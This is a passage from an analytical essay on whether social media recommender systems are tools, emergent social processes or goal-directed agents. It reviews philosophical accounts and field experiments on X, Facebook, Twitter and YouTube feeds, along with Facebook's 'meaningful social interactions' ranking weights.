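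Critch's main concern is competition between automated companies, which in his stories ends in human extinction. He doesn't discuss feeds, but the same idea applies to them. Suppose ten news accounts compete for the same readers, and provocative headlines get more replies. If one account stops using such headlines, the other nine gain its readers, and the feed looks much as it did before. Music Lab had a similar structure, since every world had hits but different songs became hits in different worlds.

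This kind of explanation refers more to roles and pressures than to individuals. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, writes as tkgilbert that it applies where roles, such as producer and consumer in a market, explain major decisions better than particular agents do. Critch recommends looking for the "control loop" that keeps a process going, which in the example is the competition for replies. He doesn't regard the process as an agent, and he thinks agent-based and process-based explanations are compatible, just as chemistry and biology both describe the body.

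Researchers could test whether a pattern in a feed is agent-agnostic. If a platform became permanently calmer after one prolific account left, that account mattered more than its role. The results would probably differ between participants. A large platform has many creators who could replace one another, but only one operator that sets the weights. Competition from other platforms may limit what the operator can do, but it doesn't make the operator as replaceable as one of the ten news accounts.

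### Agency between the user and the platform

Critch starts with separate participants and asks what they produce together. In *Beyond possessive agency*, the legal scholar Mbioh (2025) questions whether the participants are separate to begin with. Mbioh draws on the theorist Karen Barad, who uses "intra-action" for relations that form the parties to them, whereas "interaction" would suggest that the parties were already fully formed. On this view, agency arises in relations with other people, institutions and things, and is not something a person possesses.

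Mbioh applies this to YouTube and TikTok. He would say that when a viewer watches a fifth video in a row, neither the viewer nor the recommender alone produced the wish to watch it. The recommender learned from billions of other people's responses, and this viewer's responses now help to train it. The result is a "gravitational pull" that exists only while all the parts work together.

He supports this by arguing that platforms have so much data that they can predict measures such as watch time with more than 90% accuracy, and that the gap between prediction and behaviour has become negligible. He concludes that the word "prediction" no longer adequately describes what these systems do.

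This inference is weak. Large amounts of data make averages stable, so a service might know almost exactly what share of viewers will finish a video without knowing which ones will. If only one in ten finishes, a model that always predicts "won't finish" is right 90% of the time but has no power over anyone. We also can't tell from a model's accuracy whether a recommender changed a person. The model in the birdwatching example ends up equally accurate for a user whose interest it doubled and for one whose interest was 0.6 all along.

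The relational account is more persuasive about what users want. In the birdwatching example, the formula gives the user's interest without recommendations as 0.3, but there may be no record of what someone who has used a feed for years would have wanted without it. Mbioh is particularly concerned about people in distress who don't know what they are looking for. Someone whose marriage has collapsed may find advice from a therapist, or from a self-appointed guru who blames everything on the other partner. Such a person may have no settled preference for the feed to satisfy or distort, and may form their view of the marriage while watching.

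The view of the feed as an emergent social process is less persuasive when someone opens the app to play a particular song. We can also accept that people form preferences while using a feed and still distinguish people from platforms. In Zhao and colleagues' simulation, users remain separate individuals even though their opinions and connections develop together.

### Designed rules and undesigned results

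Critics object that calling a feed emergent hides the choices of its designers, and the experiments themselves provide good evidence for this. Sorting songs by downloads made Music Lab's hits bigger. Favouring much-reposted posts produced a good deal of the inequality on Larooij and Törnberg's platform. Reposting, which made a large difference in Zhao and colleagues' model, is a feature a company can leave out.

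Defenders of the emergent description can accept all this and reply that people may design a rule without designing its results. Larooij and Törnberg had written every rule of the platform they were trying to improve. When they chose to show the newest posts first, they were surprised that the advantage of more partisan users grew. They suggest that extreme posts may stand out more against a neutral background. Favouring posts that score high on empathy and reasoning reduced that advantage but concentrated attention on the few posts with the highest scores.

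The objection and the reply can both be true, because a company can choose the rule without anyone choosing the result. Researchers can investigate how much the choice of rule explains by trying other rules. On Larooij and Törnberg's platform, the choice of ranking explains much of the concentration of attention but little of the partisan following. Even the partisan following might depend on design, since all six remedies left following and reposting in place. Larooij and Törnberg blame an architecture in which networks grow through emotional sharing, and companies chose that architecture too.

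The operator's knowledge can also change. A company that raises the weight on replies in its feed ranking in March may not foresee that users will quarrel more. If it measures the increase in April and keeps the weight, it may still not want the quarrels, but it can no longer claim that those in May were unexpected.

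## Platform and users as a single goal-directed system

A group can pursue a goal that no member controls. Ants can settle on a good new nest site without any ant directing the search. In *Social Machinery and Intelligence*, Cristianini, Ladyman and Scantamburlo argue that a recommender and its users work in a similar way. They accept that nobody directs what the parts do together, but conclude that the whole is an agent with its own goal.

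Two of them had taken a different view in 2018, when Burr and colleagues treated only the software as the agent and the user as the other party. The later paper treats users as parts of the agent. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, a 2026 review, notes that much of the research still looks at one person dealing with one system, although many systems now operate at a far larger scale.

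### Social machines and the labelling game

Cristianini and colleagues define an agent as any system whose actions can change at least one thing in its environment. An agent is autonomous if its internal states and processes determine what it does, in a way that depends on its interactions with the environment. A thermostat is autonomous in this sense, but an assembly-line worker who follows precise instructions is not, because someone else has chosen the worker's actions. An excavator is not autonomous by itself, but it forms an autonomous system together with its driver.

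An autonomous agent is goal-driven, or "teleological", if people can model it as choosing actions for their expected utility and, on average, it does better than random at bringing about some outcome. That outcome is its goal, even if someone else set it. American eels tend to migrate to the Sargasso Sea, but each finds its own way.

In a social machine, people and technical artefacts together perform a task that no single part could. The participants interact through a structured interface, such as a ballot paper or an app, which limits what they can do. Tim Berners-Lee and Mark Fischetti introduced the term in 1999. Cristianini and colleagues also apply it to assembly lines and bureaucracies.

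Cristianini and colleagues contrast crowdsourcing with recommendation. A customer who wants a million photographs labelled can send instructions to paid workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The customer decides what the workers and the system as a whole do, so neither is autonomous. On YouTube, viewers pick videos for their own reasons, and no planner decides which videos will trend. The service uses each choice to recommend videos to other people. Cristianini and colleagues count both the viewers and the system as a whole as autonomous. They leave creators out of this example, although creators respond to the feed too.

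Their clearest example of a difference in goals is the ESP game, an online game for labelling pictures. Software pairs players at random and shows both the same picture. The players can't communicate and score only if they type the same word, so their best strategy is to type the most likely description. Random guesses would rarely match, so a word that both players type is a good label for the picture. The players want points, while the system accumulates accurate labels.

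According to Cristianini and colleagues, 5,000 people playing the game in pairs can label more than 400 million images in a month. Each pair would have to label nearly four images a minute, day and night, so the figure must be a projection from the speed of play. Cristianini and colleagues add that the game as a whole becomes autonomous once the software itself chooses the players and pictures, for instance to label as many pictures as possible.

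| Social machine | What participants want | Goal of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | Pay | Whatever task the customer sets |
| ESP game | Points and fun | Accurate labels |
| eBay auction | A low price, without revealing how much they would pay | Finding the bidder who will pay most |
| YouTube | Entertainment or information | Clicks and watch time |

### The purpose of a system

To identify the goal of the whole system, Cristianini and colleagues use the principle that the purpose of a system is what it does. They cite it from *What is cybernetics?* (2002) by Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who worked in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. Under this principle, if a video service's net effect is to increase clicks, that is its purpose, even if its designers want it to find beneficial videos.

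Cristianini and colleagues combine the agent view with the emergent view. Ants coordinate by leaving marks that other ants respond to. Viewers' choices likewise leave traces in a service's records, which the recommender uses to influence what later viewers watch. Viewers and the recommender therefore interact without a controller, as in the emergent view. A traffic jam also emerges without a controller, but it has no goal, whereas Cristianini and colleagues think a feed's interactions move the whole system towards more engagement.

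Cristianini and colleagues distinguish a system's goals from those of its parts, so the platform and its users together could have this goal even if no part does. One standard response to John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers messages in Chinese by following a manual, without understanding a word, makes the same distinction for understanding. It holds that the man, the manual and the room together might understand Chinese even though the man doesn't. Cristianini and colleagues discuss the thought experiment but take no position on understanding.

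### The company as the agent

A simpler candidate for the agent is the company that runs the feed. Christian List and Philip Pettit developed an account of group agency on which some organised groups, such as firms, courts and states, are agents over and above their members. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, sets three conditions for an intentional agent:

- It has states that represent how things are, which work as beliefs.
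- It has states that represent how it would like things to be, which work as desires or goals.
- It can act on its environment in pursuit of those goals, in line with those beliefs.

List argues that social scientists can't make sense of what firms do without attributing goals to them, which gives us a provisional reason to think firms really have goals. The argument doesn't extend to the pedestrians who happen to be on a street, because calling them a single agent would explain nothing, or to workers on strike, who act together but remain separate agents.

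A company's decision can also differ from what every manager wants. Suppose three managers agree that they will raise the weight on replies only if three claims are true, and they vote on each claim separately.

| | Replies lengthen visits | Longer visits raise revenue | Advertisers won't mind the quarrels | Raise the weight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Manager B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
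| Manager C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The company accepts each claim by two votes to one and raises the weight, although all three managers think it shouldn't. List and Pettit showed more generally that a group that wants rational views can't always settle each question from its members' opinions on that question alone.

Not everyone accepts that groups are agents. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) contrasts List and Pettit's account with one based on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work, in which individuals synchronise their intentions.

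If the company is the agent, the feed is its tool, as in the tool description, and users are people it deals with. List treats group agents as artificial intelligence that runs on "social" hardware, and expects new technology to blur the line between social and electronic hardware. This leaves room for an agent made partly of users. But the closest things a feed has to beliefs and desires are the model's predictions and the objective, and both belong to the ranking service. Cristianini and colleagues point out that the service couldn't do its job without users' choices. But just as a camera needs light that isn't part of it, the service can depend on users without their being part of it.

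Counting users as parts of the agent also fits awkwardly with the definition of an agent as something that changes its environment. If viewers are inside the machine, getting them to watch longer changes the machine itself, not its environment. Cristianini and colleagues could reply that for any one viewer, the agent is the software and all the other viewers, and the environment is that one viewer. They also allow an agent's goal to be keeping its own internal state steady, as a body does with its temperature.

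### Changing one part at a time

Suppose a video service trains its model on viewers' records and ranks videos to increase watch time. Changing one element while keeping the others fixed helps show where the goal comes from.

If engineers replace a recommender's model with a different kind of neural network trained on the same records, viewers may hardly notice, since models trained on the same data tend to behave alike. The goal, the company and the users' habits all persist. Cristianini and colleagues can explain this easily, because they regard the parts of a social machine as interchangeable. For example, an Uber car could have a human driver or a robot without requiring changes to the rest of the system. But a company can also replace its equipment without changing its goals, so the case only counts against treating the model alone as the agent.

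If the engineers also deleted the records, recommendations would be poor until viewers had supplied new records. The quality of recommendations depends heavily on past users' choices, even if those users aren't parts of an agent.

Suppose a service closes in one country and opens in another with the same model. If the model is frozen, it recommends the old audience's favourites and watch time falls. If it keeps learning, watch time recovers, but with different videos, such as cooking instead of political quarrels. If the system's purpose was to increase watch time, that purpose has survived the replacement of every user, which suggests that it didn't depend on who they were. If the purpose was to spread quarrels, it has disappeared, although the model's objective hasn't changed. Beer's principle that a system's purpose is "what it does" doesn't determine which description of what it does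 is right.

If a platform's users change, what the company wants may change too. Sun (2026), in *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents*, expects recommenders to serve a growing mix of people and AI agents acting for them. If an agent picks two videos for its owner and ignores the rest, the time it spends on the site is a poor measure of anyone's attention. The company would then have a reason to abandon watch time as its objective.

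A company can change the goal its feed works towards without changing the viewers or the model. Suppose the model already predicts several responses, including how long viewers will watch and whether they will later say they were glad they watched. If the company moves the weight from the first prediction to the second, the order of the videos can change immediately. The company's own goal may stay the same, as it did when Netflix stopped judging its recommender by errors in predicted ratings but still wanted customers to keep paying.

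This third case is the strongest evidence that the company is the source of the goal. Cristianini and colleagues would reply that an agent can be autonomous even when someone else sets its goal, as with the eels. They would then be defending the machine's autonomy in choosing its actions while conceding that its goal came from outside.

They also make a stronger claim, that designers may fail to give a complex system the goal they intend. As evidence that nobody is in control, they cite social media companies' struggle to stop unwanted content from circulating. But such content could persist without the system having a rival goal, either because users keep posting it or because the company still rewards the engagement it brings.

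An excavator is autonomous only together with its driver. Similarly, if staff keep steering a feed, as Twitter's engineers did by adjusting its weights, the autonomous system may be the platform, its users and the company together.

### Side effects, weak tests and markets

On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander objects that Beer's principle would imply that the purpose of New York's buses is to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide, and that the purpose of a cancer hospital is to cure two-thirds of its patients. The emissions are a side effect, and the hospital tries to cure as many patients as it can. Applied to feeds, the principle would count every quarrel and every drained phone battery as a purpose of the system.

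Cristianini and colleagues also distinguish a system's purpose from its side effects. They say the purpose of the ESP game is to produce labels, but describe the labelling of YouTube's videos through viewers' choices as a side effect. They give no rule for telling the two apart. Beer accepted in 1979 that an observer attributes a purpose to a system, which makes it harder to use his principle to show that a feed has a goal of its own.

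In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, a reader defends a better rule, that a system can be said to have a purpose if it adapts to opposition and continues towards the same result. If New York bought electric buses, the bus company wouldn't look for other ways to emit carbon dioxide, so emitting it isn't the company's purpose. By contrast, if a company removed quarrels from its feed and the service found other ways to keep people watching, that would suggest that watch time was the goal and the quarrels were a means. Cristianini and colleagues could adopt this rule, since they quote the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's view that goal-seeking behaviour is stable around an equilibrium. Alexander accepts the word "purpose" for undesigned systems with no humans in them, but a feed is designed and involves humans.

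"Better than random" is also a weak test of having a goal. Suppose a page has room for one film, and film A would get 900 clicks and film B 600. A most-popular list shows A. That beats the average of 750 from a coin toss, so the list counts as pursuing clicks. But in the earlier example with a banner over the top slot, the list averaged 825 clicks a week, the same as a coin toss between the two orders. Cristianini and colleagues accept that the same behaviour can be goal-driven in one environment and not in another. So on their test, adding a banner can mean the list no longer has a goal, even though its rule hasn't changed.

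Cristianini and colleagues take the word "purposeful" from Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), who used it more strictly. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* argues that only some machines are purposeful. A target-seeking torpedo is heading for a final state, whereas a clock runs in an orderly way without heading for one. The paper reserves "teleological" for behaviour under negative feedback, in which a system corrects itself according to how far it still is from its goal. A list that makes popular films more popular has positive feedback, which involves no such correction. Cristianini and colleagues could answer that a learning recommender does correct itself when it drops videos that fail to hold people's attention. This would defend the claim for some feeds, but not for the most-popular list.

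Markets are harder to exclude. Cristianini and colleagues list them among social machines and compare the ESP game to Adam Smith's "invisible hand", in which people serve an overall goal by pursuing their own interests. They seem willing to accept that some markets are agents. This is easiest to accept for an eBay auction, because someone designed its rules to find the highest bidder. They also identify the goal of such a system with its Nash equilibrium, a state in which no participant can gain by being the only one to change strategy. But a system can reach an equilibrium without having a goal, as a marble does when it rolls back to the bottom of a bowl after a push, without looking for a new way to get there.

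List's standard separates these cases better. Economists treat a firm as an agent to explain its decisions, but they can explain many prices through the choices of buyers and sellers, without attributing a goal to the market. Cristianini and colleagues don't show that a feed is more like a firm than a market in this respect. The company's objective and the responses of users and creators may already explain what the feed does. Treating platform and users as one agent would add to that explanation if it predicted behaviour those facts didn't, such as a feed that circumvented a new objective and went back to maximising watch time.

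## What experiments on live feeds show about where effects come from

When a feed changes what people think or do, the cause may be the ranking, the users' own choices, or the two together. Suppose a user sees 10 hostile posts a day in a chronological feed. If the service ranks posts from the same accounts by predicted engagement, the number rises to 14. If the feed stays chronological but the user follows a few new accounts, the number rises to 11. With both changes, it rises to 20, because the ranking introduces the user to hostile accounts and the user follows some of them.

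The ranking alone accounts for four of the ten extra posts, and the user's choices alone account for one. The other five appear only when the two act together, so it would be arbitrary to credit them to either. Messing, a co-author of a 2015 study of Facebook, had stated that individual choices did more than algorithms to determine what people saw. In *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, he writes that this ignored the possible influence of the systems that recommend friends.

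### Accounts that people keep following

In 2023, X users could choose between a chronological feed of the accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed that added posts from other accounts. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). They randomly assigned active US users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample is the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, about 85% of whom said they used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

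Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers could therefore study switching in both directions, comparing users who switched with those who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

Among people who started on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those assigned to the algorithm called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The group moved to the algorithm was also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The table gives results for groups of survey questions in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. For the political attitudes, positive numbers mean a shift in a conservative or pro-Kremlin direction.

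| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that the Trump investigations are unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All attitudes to policies and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

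Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome except partisanship and affective polarisation (hostility towards the opposing party), while switching it off had no statistically significant effects. The shifts were modest. A change of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of a group of 100 people to about 55th place. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the change, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

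Switching the algorithm off did not undo its effect on political attitudes. The second column does not show negative numbers of similar size, even though that comparison had about three times as many participants.

To find out why, the researchers recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feeds and 14.6% of the chronological ones. The algorithmic feeds also had more posts by political activists than the chronological ones, and less than half as many by news organisations.

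Participants then followed some of the accounts they had discovered. Among those who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of the people assigned to the algorithmic feed followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those assigned to stay on the chronological one. Switching the algorithm off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts people followed. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that people keep following accounts the algorithm showed them, and so keep seeing those accounts' posts after they leave the algorithmic feed.

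To isolate the effect of following, the researchers worked out what participants would have seen in a chronological feed at the end of the experiment, even if they had been using the algorithm. In that feed, the share of posts by conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher for people who had switched to the algorithm than for those who had stayed on the chronological feed. A chronological feed sorts only by time, so the gap comes from whom people followed. For the same user, moving from the chronological to the algorithmic feed raised the share of conservative posts by 2.9 points. Following may therefore have changed feeds more than the ranking did directly, but the 9.0-point estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6 to 15.5. The algorithm and users also produced this gap jointly, because the algorithm introduced the accounts and users decided to follow them.

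The explanation has a weak point because people had chosen their earlier feeds themselves, even though the researchers randomly assigned feeds during the experiment. Someone who chose a chronological feed may react differently to an algorithm from someone who never changed the setting. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the two groups to match in age, education and other characteristics, but they acknowledge that a trait such as a desire for control could still explain part of it. A stronger test would move chronological users to the algorithm and then, after some weeks, move a random half of them back.

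### Why the 2020 experiments found so little

The X experiment was partly meant to explain an earlier result. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months during the 2020 US election. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). Those with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms, but neither their political knowledge nor their polarisation changed significantly.

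Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that on Facebook a chronological feed raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds and cut exposure to uncivil content by almost half. In a companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers reduced what 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including affective polarisation and belief in false claims.

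Guess and colleagues tested only switching the algorithm off, which had no political effect on Facebook or on X. If Facebook users had also spent years following accounts the algorithm showed them, a chronological feed would have kept showing posts from those accounts. Gauthier and colleagues point to a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less polarised. This fits their explanation, because deactivation also removes the posts of followed accounts.

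However, the asymmetry can't fully explain the earlier result. On X, affective polarisation didn't change even when people switched the algorithm on, so introducing Facebook users to the algorithm might also have left their feelings about the other party unchanged.

The comparison group is also a problem. Meta, which owns both platforms, introduced 63 emergency changes to Facebook's news feed at the start of November 2020 to push down untrustworthy news about the election. Courthouse News reports that Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues found these changes cut users' views of misinformation by at least 24%. So for part of the experiment, participants who kept the algorithm had a version that limited untrustworthy news more than usual. This matters most for the finding that chronological feeds contained more untrustworthy content, because the usual algorithm might have shown more of it than the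 modified version did.

### Reordering the same posts

Switching feeds changes many things at once. On Facebook, the chronological feed contained less incivility but more political content, and the effects of these two differences could have cancelled out. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed only one feature of X's algorithmic feed. Their browser extension reordered the feed before the user saw it.

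A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes that earlier research had identified as threats to democracy, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. A post that expressed at least four of the eight counted as hostile. In one experiment, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds. People in the control groups also installed the extension, but it didn't change the order of their posts.

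The 1,256 people who finished the study were all Democrats or Republicans, and at least 5% of the posts in their feeds were political. They took part for ten days during the 2024 election campaign, and the extension left every feed unchanged for the first three days. The day after the study, they rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
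|---|---|---|
| Participants who finished | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Change in warmth towards the other party | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |
| Change in anger while using the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |

The researchers estimate that each change in warmth equals about three years of the long-term trend in hostility between the US parties. The direction of the effects is more certain than their size, since both confidence intervals come close to zero. Questions shown in the feed during the week gave similar results for warmth. The changes in anger had faded by the final survey. Northeastern University reports that the version published in *Science* in 2025 also found shifts of about two points in each direction.

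In this experiment, the ranking caused the difference. Random assignment made the groups comparable, and participants were very unlikely to have been responding as they thought the study wanted, since about three quarters reported noticing no effect on their experience of X. But the extension could only move posts that people had written. Before the intervention, 10.6% of the posts participants saw were hostile. On a platform where hardly anyone wrote hostile posts, the same rule would have moved few posts.

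The result also doesn't contradict the null findings on affective polarisation. Piccardi and colleagues removed most of one kind of post from the feeds of politically interested people and asked about their feelings the next day. The other experiments replaced the whole feed or reduced content from like-minded sources, and measured attitudes after weeks or months. Nobody knows whether the two-point change would last that long.

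### Clicks and considered preferences

Twitter's ranking could favour hostile posts without its engineers wanting it to. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) examined which posts the platform's engagement ranking selected in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten posts in the ranked feed and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all of these posts, shown in random order.

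Posts from the ranked feed expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than the newest posts, and 0.24 more hostility towards the other political side. After reading the ranked posts, users felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about that side.

The researchers also asked users, for each post, whether they wanted to see posts like it. Overall, users wanted the ranked feed's posts slightly more than the chronological feed's, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted its political posts less, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so time spent was a poor guide to which political posts users wanted.

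Users helped produce the angrier feed, because the ranking learns from their clicks and replies. But their clicks and replies differed from what they said they wanted when they thought about it, so it is harder to say how much of the result to credit to their choices.

Milli and colleagues examined what a feed based on users' considered answers would look like by keeping the ten posts each user most wanted from the roughly 20 they had rated. This selection was less angry and hostile than the engagement ranking, but mostly because it dropped posts by the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Users might have welcomed civil posts from opponents, but the pool may have contained few, because it had only about 20 posts and engagement ranking had picked half of them.

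The audit measured reactions to single posts at one point in time, and its chronological baseline wasn't free of the algorithm's influence. The X experiment later showed that a ranked feed can change whom people follow. If earlier rankings had led users to follow angrier accounts, the algorithm also caused some of the anger in the "newest posts" group, and the comparison would understate the algorithm's total effect.

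### Separating YouTube's influence from its viewers' tastes

Another way to separate ranking from choice is to let software make the choices. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) started with 125 recorded viewing histories of real Americans, 32 from people who watched mostly centrist news and 93 from people who watched far-right videos. Such viewers are rare, so the researchers deliberately included far more of them than a random sample would.

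For each history, four bots with their own YouTube accounts watched the same 60 videos, which gave the recommender the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed fixed rules:

- Play the first video in the sidebar.
- Play a random video from the top 30 in the sidebar.
- Play a random video from the top 15 on the homepage.

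The researchers gave each video a partisan score based on its channel, and calculated:

preference = score of the person's videos − score of the rule-following bot's videos

For example, if the person's next videos averaged 0.20 and the bot's averaged 0.12, the difference of 0.08 would be the estimated effect of the person's preference. A negative difference would mean that following the recommender leads to more partisan videos than the person would otherwise watch.

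On average, the result was positive for all three rules, so the bots that relied on recommendations ended up with more moderate videos than the people did. The gap was small for centrists and larger for heavy viewers of far-right videos. Each additional far-right video among the first 60 widened it by 0.002 to 0.003. Twenty such videos would add 0.04 to 0.06, at least half a standard deviation on this scale. Results were similar for viewers of far-left videos.

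In a second experiment, bots watched 30 far-right videos and then switched to videos from a centrist person's history. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 more videos. A few remained on the homepage even after 90, and they faded more slowly if the bot had first watched 120 far-right videos.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that YouTube's recommender, on its own, leads people to ever more extreme videos. They apply to desktop viewing after 2019, when YouTube changed its system to recommend less borderline content. The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

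The word "preference" is more doubtful. The real viewers had built up their YouTube histories with the recommender running. If it had helped someone acquire a taste for far-right videos a year earlier, the subtraction would count that taste as the viewer's own. The same would happen if a viewer picked the only extreme video on a homepage with 14 moderate ones. A bot choosing at random would usually pick a moderate video, but the viewer could pick the extreme one there only because YouTube offered it.

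Bots also can't be persuaded, so the method can measure where recommendations lead for a given history but not whether they change anyone's mind. It therefore doesn't test Russell's claim that recommenders learn to change people's preferences.

### One person's feed in an unchanged network

When researchers assign individuals to different feeds, everyone else's feed stays the same. Suppose a creator gets 10,000 views for a hostile post and 6,000 for a calm one. If researchers halve the views of hostile posts among 1% of the audience, the hostile post still gets 9,950 views, so the creator has no reason to change. If the platform applied the same rule to everybody, the hostile post would get 5,000 views, fewer than the calm one. Creators might then write fewer hostile posts, and even users who liked such posts would see fewer of them. An experiment on 1% of the audience would miss this effect,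 even if that 1% included millions of people.

The 2020 experiments were limited because, as Iyer notes, people with chronological feeds still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were algorithmic. Those feeds may have influenced what the friends posted or shared. In another of these experiments, Princeton SPIA reports, researchers removed all reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds for three months. The users saw less political news and knew less about current events, but their political attitudes didn't change. This result doesn't necessarily contradict Larooij and Törnberg, who blame reposting for much of what went wrong on their simulated platform. They were concerned with how reposting builds networks of followers, and everyone else on Facebook could still reshare.

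The unmeasured effects could increase or reduce the harm. Milli and colleagues suggest that engagement ranking may do more harm in the long run than their audit found, if people learn from it to write angrier posts. But people might also tire of angry posts, or creators might find new ways to provoke that a ranking rule doesn't catch.

Meta's emergency changes in November 2020 affected the whole platform, so they could have changed what creators posted. But because everyone's feed changed at once, there was no comparison group, and it is hard to separate the effect of the new settings from that of the election. A company could do better by randomly selecting some communities from a set that have little contact with one another, such as users of different languages, and changing the feed for everyone in those selected. Music Lab similarly kept its groups of listeners apart. Communities on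 a large platform are never completely separate, and there are far fewer of them than users, so such an experiment would detect only fairly large effects.

### How the results bear on the three descriptions

The reordering experiment is the best evidence for describing recommender systems as tools. The experimenters changed one rule, left the rest of the system alone, and got a change in the direction they had predicted, as they should with an adjustable tool.

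The asymmetry on X fits the emergent description better, because part of the effect is stored in the connections between users and accounts and so persists after the algorithm is switched off. The ranking code alone wouldn't lead someone to expect this. Yet the result is also compatible with the tool description, since a tool's effects can outlast its use. The emergent description in its full sense also requires that nobody intended the result, which the experiment can't establish. Gauthier and colleagues mention earlier research that found the platform's algorithm favouring right-wing content long before Elon Musk bought the company. This makes it less likely that his politics explain the whole pattern, but doesn't show what anyone at the company intended.

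None of the studies supports the agent description over the other two. People used Facebook and Instagram less when they left the algorithmic feeds, which we would expect whether the feeds were agents pursuing engagement or tools that a company built to increase it. The anger in Twitter's ranked feed fits all three descriptions. An operator could have chosen a poor measure, an agent could have learned that anger increases engagement, or users, creators and the ranking could have gradually produced the anger by responding to one another. YouTube's sidebar adapted quickly when the bots changed their viewing, but a most-popular list also changes with people's clicks, even though it fails Kenton and colleagues' test for agency.

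The 2020 feed changes had no detectable effect on political attitudes, but this doesn't favour describing recommender systems as tools, agents or social processes. A tool can have weak effects, an agent can pursue watch time without affecting anyone's politics, and a social process can continue when a few of its participants get a different feed.

The reordering experiment could also help test the view that platform and users form one goal-directed system. X's recommender kept choosing posts while the extension moved the hostile ones out of sight. A system pursuing engagement should compensate by sending those users other posts that hold their attention equally well. Researchers could look for this by comparing the two groups' feeds as X sent them, without the extension's reordering, though seven days may be too short for a difference to appear.

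## What each description implies for tuning and control

Suppose users complain that a feed rewards angry argument. Someone who regards the recommender as a tool will look for a setting to change. Someone who regards it as an agent will ask what goal it pursues and whether it is achieving it in a way nobody wanted. Someone who sees an emergent process will look at the rules under which people post, reply and share. Facebook has tried changing settings on a very large scale.

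### Changing the weights

In late 2017, Facebook's users were commenting, liking and resharing less. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* draws on internal documents to describe the company's response. In little more than a month, staff built a metric called "meaningful social interactions", and from early 2018 Facebook ranked its news feed to increase it. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text earned five, and a "significant" comment, which needed roughly five different words, earned 30. Facebook could multiply these points by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.3 for strangers, which made a stranger's significant comment worth 9.

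Staff had some basis for these numbers. They had asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They had also studied experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, to estimate how much more people would then post. But a condolence and an insult of the same length earned the same 30 points, and Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society noticed that the document mentions no questions about what the posts or comments said.

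Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report that the change did much of what the company wanted, slowing the fall in comments and mostly improving the number of daily users. It also changed what creators wrote. One Polish political party estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that they tried not to attack opponents harshly, but "you use what works".

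These accounts come from interested parties, since a politician may prefer to blame an algorithm for a nasty campaign, but they are still unusually direct evidence about why creators changed. They get some support from an internal analysis from November 2018, which found that posts linking to the publisher BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and that the problem extended to other popular publishers. This doesn't show that the negative comments caused the clicks, because a provocative article may attract both.

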